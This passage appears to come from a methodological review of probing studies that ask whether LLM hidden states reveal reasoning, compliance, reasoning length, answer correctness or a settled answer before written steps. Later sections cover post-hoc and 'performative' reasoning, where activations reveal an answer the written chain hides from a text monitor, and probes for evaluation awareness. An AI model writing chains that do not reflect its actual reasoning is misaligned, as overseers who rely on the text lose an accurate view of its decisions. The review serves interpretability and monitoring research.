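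A probe for the phrase might respond to instructions in general. *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024) looked for a direction that predicts whether a model's response will comply with an instruction. On tasks the probe was not trained on, it ranked a compliant case above a non-compliant one with a probability of 0.74 to 0.88. On new types of instruction, the probability was close to 0.5, no better than guessing.

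They then examined what the direction represents by rewording prompts and by varying how familiar the task was and how hard the instruction was. The direction lined up best with the changes caused by rewording. If that holds generally, two prompts could differ along an "instruction-following" direction just because they are worded differently, and "Let's think step by step" could shift the states along it for the same reason. However, the test used only 20 prompts with one type of instruction in two Llama-2 models, and it didn't cover requests for reasoning.

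Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, found little sign of a universal signal. They trained probes to tell whether a response satisfied its instruction in nine tasks, such as writing a sentence of a given length, producing JSON or adopting a formal tone. A general probe trained on all nine was less accurate than the average specialist in each of three models:

| Model | Average of nine specialist probes | General probe |
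|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The gaps are modest, and the averages include layers and tokens where no probe did well. Transfer between tasks is more informative. Most specialist probes did poorly on other tasks, with exceptions such as Llama's topic probe, which scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on sentiment and word exclusion. Probes for word count, character count, JSON and word exclusion passed 0.9 within the first layers, while those for tone, topic and sentiment peaked later. Simple properties of the output are therefore easy to detect early in the network, which is a reason to match format and length before concluding that a probe has detected reasoning.

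Rocchetti and Ferrara also report that accuracy stayed near 50% until the response began, and infer that the models monitor compliance as they write and do little planning beforehand. Heo and colleagues, however, could predict compliance from the input. The two results may not conflict, because Rocchetti and Ferrara built their data by pairing prompts with correct and incorrect responses, partly from existing datasets. If the model read those responses instead of writing its own, and each prompt had both kinds, its state before the response would be the same in either case. The probe would then have to score 50% there whether or not the model plans, just as it must on question tokens that come before the phrase.

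Neither study shows that a probe for the phrase detects compliance. In an ordinary comparison it probably wouldn't, because the model complies in both conditions, whether it is told to reason or to answer immediately.

### Four cells instead of two

An ordinary comparison uses a step-by-step prompt that produced reasoning and a direct prompt that produced a bare answer. The prompt and the response change together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A crossed design also includes a step-by-step prompt followed by a bare answer and a direct prompt followed by reasoning.

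Devbunova used such a design to separate a prompt's purpose from its layout. It included the reformatted requests that the original probe misclassified as tests, along with casual sentences from a dialogue test. The original probe made the opposite error on the casual sentences, classifying none of them as tests, but after retraining on all four cells it classified them all as tests. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the original probe was responding to layout rather than formality.

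*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites this as recovery of a genuine signal about context, which slightly overstates the result. Both deployment cells contained ShareGPT requests, either original or rewritten, while the test cells came from other datasets, so the retrained probe could have learned to recognise ShareGPT's content. An experiment on "Let's think step by step" can avoid this problem by using the same questions in all four cells.

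In this invented example, each state has a single score along a supposed signature, and the scores vary very little within a cell. The table gives the average score in each cell under four possible explanations.

| Prompt | Response | Tracks the prompt | Tracks the response | Tracks both | Tracks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Reasoned | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Step by step | Direct | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
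| Direct | Reasoned | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Direct | Direct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

An ordinary study has only the top and bottom rows, where the values are 5 and 1 whether the signature tracks the prompt, the response or both. The middle rows are needed to distinguish these explanations. If the signature tracks the prompt, the two cells with the step-by-step prompt group together. If it tracks the response, the two cells with reasoned responses do. If it tracks whether the response complies with the prompt, the top and bottom rows group together, and an ordinary study finds no difference.

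Write $s$ for the average score in a cell, with the prompt first and the response second, and S, D and R for step by step, direct and reasoned. The effects of the prompt and the response are

$$\text{prompt} = \frac{(s_{SR}-s_{DR})+(s_{SD}-s_{DD})}{2}, \qquad \text{response} = \frac{(s_{SR}-s_{SD})+(s_{DR}-s_{DD})}{2}.$$

In the "tracks both" column, the prompt effect is 3 and the response effect is 1, so this signature depends mostly on the prompt but also reflects the response. In the compliance column, both effects are zero.

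The middle cells tend to be small, which makes overall accuracy misleading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 step-by-step prompts produce 95 reasoned responses and five direct ones, and 100 direct prompts produce ten reasoned responses and 90 direct ones. A probe that detects only the prompt would predict the type of response correctly in 185 of 200 cases, or 92.5%, but would be wrong on all 15 responses that don't match their prompt. Only those 15 can be used to distinguish a prompt detector from a response detector, so a study should report them separately and collect more of them.

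They are also likely to be unusual. If a model given a direct prompt writes steps mainly when the question is hard, difficulty is again a confound in that cell. A researcher would remove it by sampling several responses to each question under each prompt and keeping only the questions that produced responses both with and without steps under both prompts. The researcher must then read the hidden state at a token in the response, because all responses to one prompt start from the same hidden state at the prompt's last token.

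### When the model ignores its first instruction

The forum post *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content* describes an experiment that filled one of these mismatched cells, though it tested styles of reasoning rather than the phrase. Llama 3.2 3B was prompted to use five styles: linear, analogical, Socratic, contrastive and dialectical. In the final run, the instructions required all five to look like the same kind of prose. A classifier identified the style about 70% of the time from statistics of the model's internal processing, mainly its attention and its stored memory of earlier tokens.

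A classifier that saw only the words of the responses came within two percentage points of that. Controlling the format had left clues in the text, and words like "however" and "in contrast" gave away the contrastive style. On topics held out from training, a small network trained on the internal statistics scored 78%, while one trained on the words scored 14%. But 14% is below the 20% expected from guessing among five styles, so the low text score reflects overfitting more than what the text contained.

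In the mismatched cell, the system prompt asked for Socratic reasoning, but the user's message told the model to write linearly. The model wrote linearly, and the classifier could not tell these responses from ordinary linear ones, scoring 50%. The post concludes that the internal signal follows what the model does, not what it is told to do. A signature of reasoning should behave this way, but the signal could just as well have followed the more recent instruction, which was to write linearly. The experiment also used one small model and only 18 responses per style in the final run, so a score of 50% doesn't rule out a moderate difference.

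The experiment offers little support for a linear signature. Linear projections did not group the five styles, a small nonlinear network grouped them better, and adding principal components of the residual stream made the results worse.

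## Do reasoned and direct responses separate when the prompt is the same?

A model that responds several times to one prompt will sometimes reason in writing and sometimes answer at once. Comparing these responses rules out the wording of the prompt as an explanation. Wang and Xu (2025), in *ThoughtProbe*, made this comparison with base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training to follow instructions. They proceeded as follows:

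1. Give Mistral-7B a GSM8K question in the plain form "Question: ... Answer:", with no request for reasoning.
2. Collect ten responses by starting from ten different likely first tokens and then always choosing the most probable next token.
3. Ask GPT-4o whether each response shows its steps. It found steps in 1,245 responses and none in 1,868.
4. Feed the questions and responses to Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-1.5, and save activations from every layer.
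5. For each layer, train a linear probe to tell the tokens of reasoned responses from the tokens of direct ones.

The probe scored above 80% in all three models with the best choice of layer and type of activation. In Mistral-7B, the best activations came from the residual stream, where accuracy improved with depth. In the other two models, attention outputs worked better, and probes on hidden states did well at some layers and badly at others, with no clear trend.

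One of the two measures was F1, which combines the share of the probe's "reasoned" labels that are correct with the share of reasoned tokens that it finds. Wang and Xu took roughly equal numbers of states from the two kinds of response, so a classifier that labeled every state "reasoned" would have an F1 of about 69%. The probe's score of just over 80% is a real but moderate improvement on that, and well short of strict linear separability. Wang and Xu first described the result as linear separability, but in the published version they claim only that the activations can be used to tell the two kinds of response apart well.

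Wang and Xu also used the probe's score to guide a search for answers. They had each model generate several continuations at a time, kept the three with the highest scores, and repeated this before collecting the answers. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, accuracy was 11.9% with ordinary decoding, 26.2% with "Let's think step by step", and 38.2% with the search. Searching with the three layers where the probe was least accurate gave only 13.8%. The score must therefore carry information that helps find good solutions, but that information could be about correctness or length as well as reasoning.

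### What counts as a reasoned response

Wang, Ma and Xu (2026), in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, later reported much higher scores with a similar design. They had GPT-4 sort Mistral-7B's responses to GSM8K questions, built 2,000 pairs, and kept a fifth of them for validation. The average F1 was as follows:

| Activations | Mistral-7B (%) | Gemma-7B (%) |
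|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward output | 81.2 | 83.5 |
| Attention output | 83.5 | 81.7 |
| Whole-layer output | 91.6 | 92.3 |

These figures don't establish linear separability, because the classifier was a two-layer neural network, which can draw curved boundaries. For example, if the reasoned states were at $(0,0)$ and $(4,4)$ and the direct ones at $(0,4)$ and $(4,0)$, no straight line would separate them, but a two-layer network could. A linear probe might have done almost as well on the same states, but Wang and colleagues also changed the labels, so comparing their scores with the earlier paper's doesn't show how much the second layer contributed.

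| Study | Counted as reasoned | Counted as direct |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Xu, first version | correct, more than 30 tokens | wrong, fewer than 30 tokens |
| Wang and Xu, published version | GPT-4o finds written steps | GPT-4o finds no steps |
| Wang and colleagues | explicit steps and a correct solution | a direct answer or irrelevant content |

The first set of labels makes the result nearly impossible to interpret. Every response labelled reasoned was correct and long, and every response labelled direct was wrong and short. Short correct answers and long wrong solutions were excluded. A probe could therefore score 100% by detecting only correctness or only length. Wang and Xu reported the same result of over 80% with these labels as with the later ones.

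The published labels are better, though the paper defines them in two ways. In the main text, a reasoned response shows correct step-by-step reasoning, but the instructions to GPT-4o require only that the response break the problem down and work through intermediate steps. A worked solution with a mistake should therefore count as reasoned under those instructions.

Even so, the probe seems to respond to correctness. Wang and Xu found that worked solutions with the right answer scored higher on average than worked solutions with the wrong one. A probe that detected only written steps should score both about the same. They conclude that the probe captures the quality of a response, which is useful for a search but makes it a worse detector of reasoning.

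A probe can certainly use information about correctness. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) used activations from late in a written solution to predict whether its final answer would be correct. At the best layer, their classifier ranked a random correct solution above a random incorrect one about 85% of the time, compared with 65% when using only the number of steps.

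Wang, Ma and Xu's labels have the same weakness in a stronger form, because a response had to be correct to count as reasoned. Their direct class also includes irrelevant text, so a classifier can improve its accuracy just by detecting whether a response is about the question. To separate these influences, a researcher would need to include worked solutions with wrong answers in the reasoned class and bare correct answers in the direct class, in similar numbers to the other responses.

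### The steps are already in the text

GPT-4o labelled the responses from their text alone, so a good enough text classifier would match its labels perfectly, and the hidden states can't do better than that. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different inputs almost surely produce different last-token states, so the states also contain nearly everything about the text that led up to them. Some function of the states must therefore recover the labels of finished responses. The probe further shows that a flat boundary recovers much of this information, often from a single token partway through the response.

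How much this separation tells us about the model, rather than about the text it has written, depends on the token at which the activations are measured. Fifty tokens into a worked solution, the text already contains equations and linking words, and the activations reflect them. Neither Wang and Xu nor Wang and colleagues report a classifier that uses only the words, so their scores can't be compared with what the text alone would give.

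The first token is also a strong clue. Wang and Xu's procedure has no randomness after that token, so the question and the first token together determine the rest of the response, including whether it contains steps. A probe that learned to recognise an opening number, like the "3" in the direct response to Megan's problem, would classify many responses correctly from the first token.

Token position is a further problem because the reasoned responses averaged 131.7 tokens and the direct ones 15.8. To balance the data, Wang and Xu used every fifth token of a reasoned response and every token of a direct one. This evens out the number of states but not their positions. If every response had its group's average length, a rule using only token position could label states after the 16th token "reasoned" and the rest "direct", and be right for more than 90% of them. The rule would do worse on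 the actual data because response lengths vary.

Token position probably doesn't fully explain the separation. Wang and Xu also plotted the probe's average score token by token, and reasoned responses generally scored above direct ones at the same position. The order was consistent for attention outputs but sometimes reversed for hidden states. A simple improvement would be to train and test the probe on one position at a time, such as the tenth token of every response, and to give a text classifier the first ten tokens.

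Gemma-2-2B and Phi-1.5 were given responses that Mistral-7B had written. For Mistral-7B, reading a response after the same prompt produces the same hidden states as writing it. For the other two, the states show how a model represents another model's worked solution, and it might never have written one like it. Wang and Xu see this as a strength because the contrast between reasoned and direct text carries over from one model to another. That is fair as a claim about recognising text, but it is little evidence of what happens inside Phi-1.5 when it reasons.

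The style of borrowed text can also matter. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), linear probes detected alterations to a model's chain of thought, including rewording that changed the style but not the meaning. Their accuracy rose sharply right after the first attention layer. A probe can therefore easily distinguish two texts with the same reasoning, and a worked solution differs from a bare number in style as well as content.

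### Thinking and answering within one response

Thinking models produce two kinds of text in a single response. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, then writes an answer for the user. Both parts follow the same prompt and concern the same question, so neither the prompt nor the question can explain a difference between them.

One way to compare thinking tokens with answer tokens is to measure their positions along the difference-in-means direction from the first to the second at a single layer. Their average positions are clearly different from about layer 5 of 32, and the gap widens in later layers. When the responses are aligned at the marker that closes the thinking, the average position changes abruptly from negative to positive at the marker in layers 5, 15 and 25.

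Word choice doesn't explain much of this. Thinking text contains more words like "wait", which could shift its average state even if nothing else differed. A control removes that effect by using only tokens that occur in both parts and subtracting, from every occurrence of a token, the midpoint between its average state in the thinking block and its average state in the answer. The direction that remains has a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the original, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a similarity very close to 0. So even a common word such as "the" has a somewhat different state in the thinking block than in the answer.

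The answer also comes after the thinking, which is usually a long chain of reasoning. But the model can skip the reasoning if it starts from an empty thinking block. Replacing the ordinary answers with these immediate ones gives a direction with a similarity of 0.86 to the original, so the direction doesn't depend on a long chain coming first. This version comes closest to comparing reasoned and direct responses, although the empty block makes the prompts slightly different.

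The direction could still simply indicate that the thinking block has ended. Every answer token, including those in immediate answers, comes after a closing marker, and no thinking token does. The marker may be an attention sink that tags all the tokens after it, which would explain the abrupt flip at the marker. The answer can also contain a worked solution, in which case the direction distinguishes exploratory text from polished text rather than reasoning from its absence.

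The separation is also between average positions, and groups with different averages can still overlap, as the earlier two-question example showed. A clear gap between the averages suggests that a linear probe would do well here, but its accuracy would have to be measured on held-out responses.

The direction varies with the subject. Directions from GSM8K, abstract algebra and college mathematics are similar to each other, as are those from philosophy and American history, but the two groups are less similar to one another. Every pair of subjects has a similarity above 0.32, much more than chance, so the directions share a component. A boundary fitted to mathematics alone would still capture much that is specific to mathematics. He and colleagues' finding of low overlap between datasets suggested a similar limit for the prompt.

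### Long chains against ordinary ones

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking General Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, compared ordinary chains of thought with long ones, which include planning, checking and backtracking. They took 100 questions each in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, along with both kinds of chain, from a dataset distilled from an early DeepSeek thinking model. They fed each question and chain to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and plotted the last token's hidden state with t-SNE.

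The two kinds of chain formed separate groups, most clearly in the middle layers and less clearly in the early and final ones. The weak separation in early layers counts against the trivial explanation that the two kinds end in different tokens.

Length remains an obvious explanation:

| Subject | Ordinary chain (tokens) | Long chain (tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 401 | 2,628 | 6.6 |
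| Physics | 365 | 2,094 | 5.7 |
| Chemistry | 357 | 1,833 | 5.1 |
| Biology | 348 | 1,607 | 4.6 |

Tang and colleagues read more from the plots than t-SNE can support. They observe that long chains are concentrated in one area, and that mathematical chains are more concentrated than those from other subjects, which they attribute to the domain knowledge that other subjects require. But Wattenberg and colleagues showed that the size of a cluster on a t-SNE plot means nothing. Tang and colleagues' own measurement of the full hidden states even suggests the opposite for long chains. They calculated an entropy that is higher when the states spread more evenly over many directions, and it was higher for long chains throughout both models.

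More importantly, both groups consist of chains of thought, so comparing them can't show what distinguishes reasoning from its absence. Suppose each hidden state had two numbers, the first for whether the text contains reasoning and the second for how long the reasoning is. Direct responses might be at $(0,0)$, ordinary chains at $(5,1)$ and long chains at $(5,9)$. Long and ordinary chains differ by $(0,8)$, which is zero in the first number. A boundary halfway between those two groups would put direct responses on the same side as ordinary chains, even though the first number perfectly separates direct responses from ordinary chains.

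Tang and colleagues also used the difference between the two averages to steer the model, which is a separate kind of evidence. As a signature, that difference relates to how a model reasons once it has started.

### Steps and operations within a chain

Sun and colleagues looked for structure inside single chains of thought. They prompted three versions of Llama 3.1 8B (the base model, an instruction-tuned model, and a thinking model distilled from DeepSeek-R1) to solve problems step by step and to begin each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on. They then trained linear probes on the hidden state at the token just before each step marker to distinguish each step from all the others.

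The probes separated step 1 with more than 99% accuracy at every layer of all three models, and step 2 reached that level by layer 2. Later steps were separated accurately only at deeper layers. For step 5, accuracy was between 58% and 77% at layer 0 and passed 90% only after layer 6.

These regions already exist in the base model. Probes trained on the base model scored 90% or more at their best layer on each of the other two models, for every step and for the final answer. Tuning a model to follow instructions or to imitate a thinking model therefore didn't create these regions, but it did change the layers at which some steps became separable.

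Some of the accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The token before "Step 1:" comes at or near the end of the prompt, which is the same for every question, while the token before any later step comes at the end of part of the solution, so a probe can distinguish them without any measure of progress. The instruction-tuned model took four steps or fewer on at least half of the problems, so at most about one state in ten comes from step 5. If the test data keep those proportions, a classifier that always answered "not step 5" would be right about 90% of the time. That baseline is much harder to beat than Sun and colleagues' control with shuffled labels, which scored 59%.

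Sun and colleagues also tested whether the probes were only detecting markers such as "Step 1:". When the prompt asked only to "Think step by step", the instruction-tuned model still used that format in 64.5% of its responses. In the rest it wrote paragraphs, separate lines, numbered lists or one solid block. Probes trained on the "Step 1:" format and applied to these other formats reached at least 84% for every step at their best layer, so the literal marker isn't essential. But step 4 comes later in the text than step 2 in any format, and they don't report how well position alone would identify the steps.

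The probes can't detect whether reasoning is present, because all the prompts ask for steps. A bare answer of "2" has no third step to compare with those in other responses. A probe trained to recognise the state before step 3 would still give that answer a score, but nothing in the training data determines what the score should be.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) classifies each passage in a chain by what it does instead of by its number. The eight operations include breaking a problem into parts, recalling a formula, deducing a consequence and doing arithmetic. GPT-5 labelled the passages and agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of the 84 they checked, so the labels contain some noise. The operations were separable on held-out passages in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B, most clearly in the middle layers.

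Their study is more useful here for its baselines than for its subject. They trained one classifier on where the passage came in the chain and others on its words, and compared these with a probe on the average hidden state of the passage. The table gives the chance of ranking a passage with the right operation above one without it, averaged over the operations:

| Classifier's input | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-31B |
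|---|---|---|
| Position in the chain | 0.718 | 0.751 |
| Words (best text classifier) | 0.849 | 0.802 |
| Hidden states | 0.937 | 0.899 |

The score of 0.937 is 0.437 above guessing, but the first two rows show that words alone account for 0.349 of that improvement. The hidden states add the remaining 0.088, which is harder to dismiss. Jeong and colleagues also tracked the hidden states of common tokens that occur in two different operations. These states were mixed together in the early layers of Qwen3-8B but separated by operation in the middle and later layers.

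Even this baseline may be too easy to beat, because the text classifiers appear to have had only the words of the passage, while a hidden state also draws on everything before it. When Jeong and colleagues stopped the first token of a passage from attending to the previous 30 tokens, its hidden state matched the passage's operation less well. A text classifier with access to those 30 tokens might close some of the gap.

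Correctness has only a small effect on these probes, unlike on Wang and Xu's. Jeong and colleagues trained them only on chains that reached the right answer, then applied them to chains from Qwen3-8B that reached a wrong one. The probes scored 0.955 on passages with a factual error and 0.971 on error-free passages from the same chains, so they could still identify a calculation as a calculation when it was mistaken.

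## Can reasoning be detected before, or without, written steps?

A probe on a half-finished solution can use the steps already written, so classifiers of finished responses reveal little about how the reasoning began. The strictest test of prediction is at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Anything a probe predicts there about the response must come from the prompt and what the model has computed from it.

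A good score still doesn't prove that the model has a plan. Questions differ in subject, length and difficulty, so a probe can predict a long solution and a wrong answer just by detecting that the question is a competition problem. As before, the probe should outperform a text classifier given the same prompt.

A probe at this token could predict whether the model will write steps, how long they will be, whether the answer will be right, or whether the steps will affect the answer. A probe that predicts one of these may not predict the others. For example, a model may write a long, correct solution but give the same answer it would have given without the steps.

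### Will the model write steps?

Keeping the prompt the same prevents a probe from succeeding just by detecting the instruction, but it also means that a probe at the last prompt token can't tell which responses will contain steps. Wang and Xu's ten responses to each question all started from the same hidden state, so if four contained steps and six didn't, the probe could at best estimate that 40% would.

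The main studies of planning before generation predict how much a model will reason. They don't test whether it will reason at all, because they asked for steps every time. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) told chat models to start their solutions with "Step 1:". In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) began every prompt with "Please reason step by step".

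For thinking models, the instruction is a poor guide to whether the model will write out its reasoning. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) told two versions of Qwen3-4B to give only the answer to each of 500 GSM8K questions. The Instruct version averaged 24 tokens per response, while the Thinking version averaged 575 and wrote more than 490 in half of its responses. A probe that detected the instruction perfectly would predict bare answers from both versions, and would often be wrong about the Thinking version.

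### How long will the reasoning be?

Dong and colleagues saved the hidden states of each prompt, let the model respond, and trained small neural networks to predict properties of the response from those states. The networks predicted the number of steps for problems from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, and the length in tokens for general chat prompts. In four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the predictions correlated strongly with the true values. The correlations were weaker, but still clearly positive, when the training and test questions came from different datasets.

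The models' own estimates were much worse. When Dong and colleagues asked them to guess the length of an answer before writing it, the chat models did only slightly better than chance, and the base versions' guesses had almost no correlation with the true length. But this comparison doesn't show how well a text classifier could have predicted the length from the prompt.

These probes also don't establish a linear pattern, because each network had a hidden layer. Dong and colleagues tried hidden layers of 1 to 1,024 units. A network with one hidden unit computes little more than a linear score, and accuracy on length and steps levelled off only at around 16 units, so a single direction probably missed some of the information.

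The predictions worked best in the middle layers and poorly in the early ones. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on following instructions about length, likewise found that the length of the upcoming response could barely be decoded from shallow layers, but that decoding improved sharply around layer 10. The probes are therefore probably not just recognising the last token.

Sheng and colleagues used a linear method. They took the hidden state at the marker that opens the thinking block, just before the first token of reasoning, and fitted a Lasso regression:

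$$\min_{w,b}\; \lVert y - (Hw + b)\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

Each row of $H$ is the hidden state for one problem, $y$ holds the number of thinking tokens for each problem, and the last term pushes many of the weights in $w$ to zero. They fitted $w$ on 90% of MATH and tested it on the rest. In thinking models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual length exceeded 0.8 and was higher in deeper layers. Their leading example reached 0.84, which corresponds to about 71% of the variance in length.

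The probe could be detecting difficulty instead. MATH problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5, and Sheng and colleagues subtracted the average state for level 1 from the average for each harder level. The four differences pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99, and were longer for harder levels. They interpret this direction as a planned amount of reasoning. But a model could represent how hard a problem is without planning anything, and its solutions to hard problems would still be longer.

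A probe's output could correlate strongly with thinking length even if the probe detected only difficulty. As an invented example, suppose the five difficulty levels have equal numbers of problems and average 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 thinking tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,000 within each level. In units of a thousand tokens, the variance is 2 between levels and 1 within them. A probe that detected only the level would have a correlation of $\sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$ with length. Measuring the correlation separately within each level would show how much remains when difficulty is held constant.

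The length of the reasoning is also harder to predict on other tasks. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tried to predict it from the first tokens of the chain of thought on 12 tasks, and found unstable and often low correlations. The two exceptions were Parity, where the model determines whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times, and a task about sums of number sequences. In both, the reasoning grows with the length of the input, so a probe can predict its length just by detecting how long the question is. Prediction was poor on a third artificial task, where the length of the reasoning depended instead on the path between two points.

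### Will the answer be right?

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B mathematics problems with a step-by-step prompt. They trained a probe on activations at the last prompt token to predict whether the final answer would be correct. For comparison, they trained a classifier using only the text, with features from BERT, a small language model from 2018. Each dataset had 10,000 training problems and 1,000 test problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50%.

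| Model and problems | Text classifier (%) | Hidden-state probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA algebra | 53.5 | 60.0 |
| Llama, olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 |
| Llama, Chinese school exercises | 66.2 | 69.1 |
| Mistral, AQuA algebra | 60.1 | 64.7 |
| Mistral, olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 |
| Mistral, Chinese school exercises | 65.5 | 67.1 |

The probe beat the text classifier in every comparison, but the text alone accounts for much of its success. For Llama on the olympiad problems, the text classifier scores 19 points above guessing, and using the hidden states adds seven. The smallest gaps could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points and Afzal and colleagues appear to have picked the best layer by its test accuracy. Their probe also had three hidden layers, so its scores don't show whether the pattern is linearly separable.

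BERT is also a weak baseline. Llama's hidden states probably represent the difficulty of an olympiad problem better than BERT's do, which would produce a gap even if they contained nothing about Llama's own upcoming attempt. A tougher test would use Mistral's hidden states to predict whether Llama succeeds. If they predicted this as well as Llama's own hidden states, the signal would be about the problem rather than Llama's attempt.

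For Llama on the olympiad problems, the probe scored 76.4% before the first token and 75.9% with the entire solution available. This suggests that the probe may be detecting the problem's difficulty, since a probe that tracked the attempt itself should have improved as the attempt unfolded. On AQuA, the score did rise, from 60.0% to 69.4%. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also provides evidence against the difficulty explanation. It balanced its sample by difficulty and found that linear probes could still predict correctness from the first few tokens of reasoning, although those tokens are already part of the response.

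Even a perfect prediction of success wouldn't show whether the steps will help, because the probe's training labels count a problem as a success whether the model solves it only with the step-by-step prompt or also without it. Llama solved 43.3% of its AQuA problems only with the prompt and 6.7% both with and without it. For Mistral on the olympiad problems, the figures were 28.1% and 22.0%.

### Will the steps affect the answer?

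Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) came closest to testing the phrase itself, in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They call reasoning post-hoc if the model's answer is settled before it writes the chain. Their prompts ended in "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded hidden states at the colon, the last token before the model starts writing its reasoning.

They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement about sports is plausible. They used 500 training questions per task to calculate the difference in means between states that led to "yes" and states that led to "no". They then scored each of 500 new questions by the cosine similarity between its state and this direction. The probe score is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" ranks above a randomly chosen "no", and both columns are averages over the five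 models.

| Task | Accuracy gained from the chain (points) | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 1.2 | 0.996 |
| Judging social behaviour | −0.2 | 0.996 |
| Judging sports statements | 9.4 | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 | 0.748 |

A single linear direction can predict the model's eventual answer almost perfectly on two tasks, before the model writes any reasoning. Prediction is less accurate on logical deduction, and Cox and colleagues suggest this is because the model works out those answers during its chain of thought.

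That explanation fits the table only loosely. The chain helps almost as much on sports as on logic, yet the sports answers are much easier to predict. Within logical deduction, the pattern reverses. Gemma 2 9B gained 24.2 points from the chain and had the highest probe score, 0.878, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest, 0.688. The smaller model was right only 62% of the time, and answers that are partly guesses are hard to predict whether or not the model uses the chain.

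A probe can also score highly when the model hasn't made a decision. These models were usually right, so a probe that detected an impossible date in the question would predict their answers well. Cox and colleagues accept a version of this explanation. They think the direction represents concepts such as plausibility, which determine the answer in context, rather than a stored "yes" or "no".

To see whether the models needed their reasoning, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. They also replaced the chain with a flawed one that implied the wrong answer. On the anachronisms task, this changed more than half of the answers in every model. So even when an answer is almost perfectly predictable in advance and the model can give it without its chain,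 a different chain can still change it.

Parity, by contrast, clearly depends on the written steps. Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict the final answer from hidden states inside the chain. In a model they had trained for such tasks, the probability of the right answer was about 0.5 until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped to 0.97. Without a chain, the model's accuracy was close to guessing.

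Suppose "Let's think step by step" leaves a signature that perfectly predicts whether steps will follow. The model writes steps for both an anachronism question and a Parity question, so the signature would be present for both, and we couldn't use it to learn that only the Parity answer depends on the steps.

To train a probe for that target, researchers would have to remove or alter the chain for each question, record whether the answer changes, and use those results as labels for the activations at the last prompt token. None of these studies did so. The closest is a method that Xu and colleagues use to skip unnecessary thinking. It stops the chain after the first five tokens if the hidden states already give a confident prediction of the answer. On Qwen3-32B, with the stricter threshold, the method skipped the chain on 16.2% of commonsense questions and on none of the Parity questions,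 and average accuracy over all tasks fell by 0.03 points.

### Internal answers and the written chain

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared what a model's activations reveal about its answer with what its text reveals. They studied two large thinking models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. At each point in the chain, they tried to predict the final choice among four options in three ways:

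- A probe combined the hidden states of all the tokens so far.
- Forced answering cut the chain short and made the model choose at once.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the text so far and could reply that it didn't yet reveal an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions that mostly need recall, the probe and forced answering did well from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps writing as if undecided even though its activations already reveal a confident answer. Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, says in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the word isn't meant to suggest deception.

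To measure this, they compared how quickly the probe and the monitor improve over the chain:

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A value near 0 means that the probe and the monitor improve at the same rate, so the measure misses a constant gap between them. If the probe were right 90% of the time throughout the chain and the monitor 20%, the value would be 0, even though the activations were always more informative than the text. Letting the monitor give no answer also delays its predictions, which can make the text look less informative than it is.

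Stopping the chain early tests more directly whether the remaining text matters. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's answer, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept about 97% of the original accuracy. Most, but not all, of the text they cut was therefore unnecessary for getting the answer right.

For 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. These responses contained 0.020 instances of backtracking, sudden realisation or second thoughts per step, compared with 0.045 in the other responses. Such moments are therefore more common when the model is uncertain, though they didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

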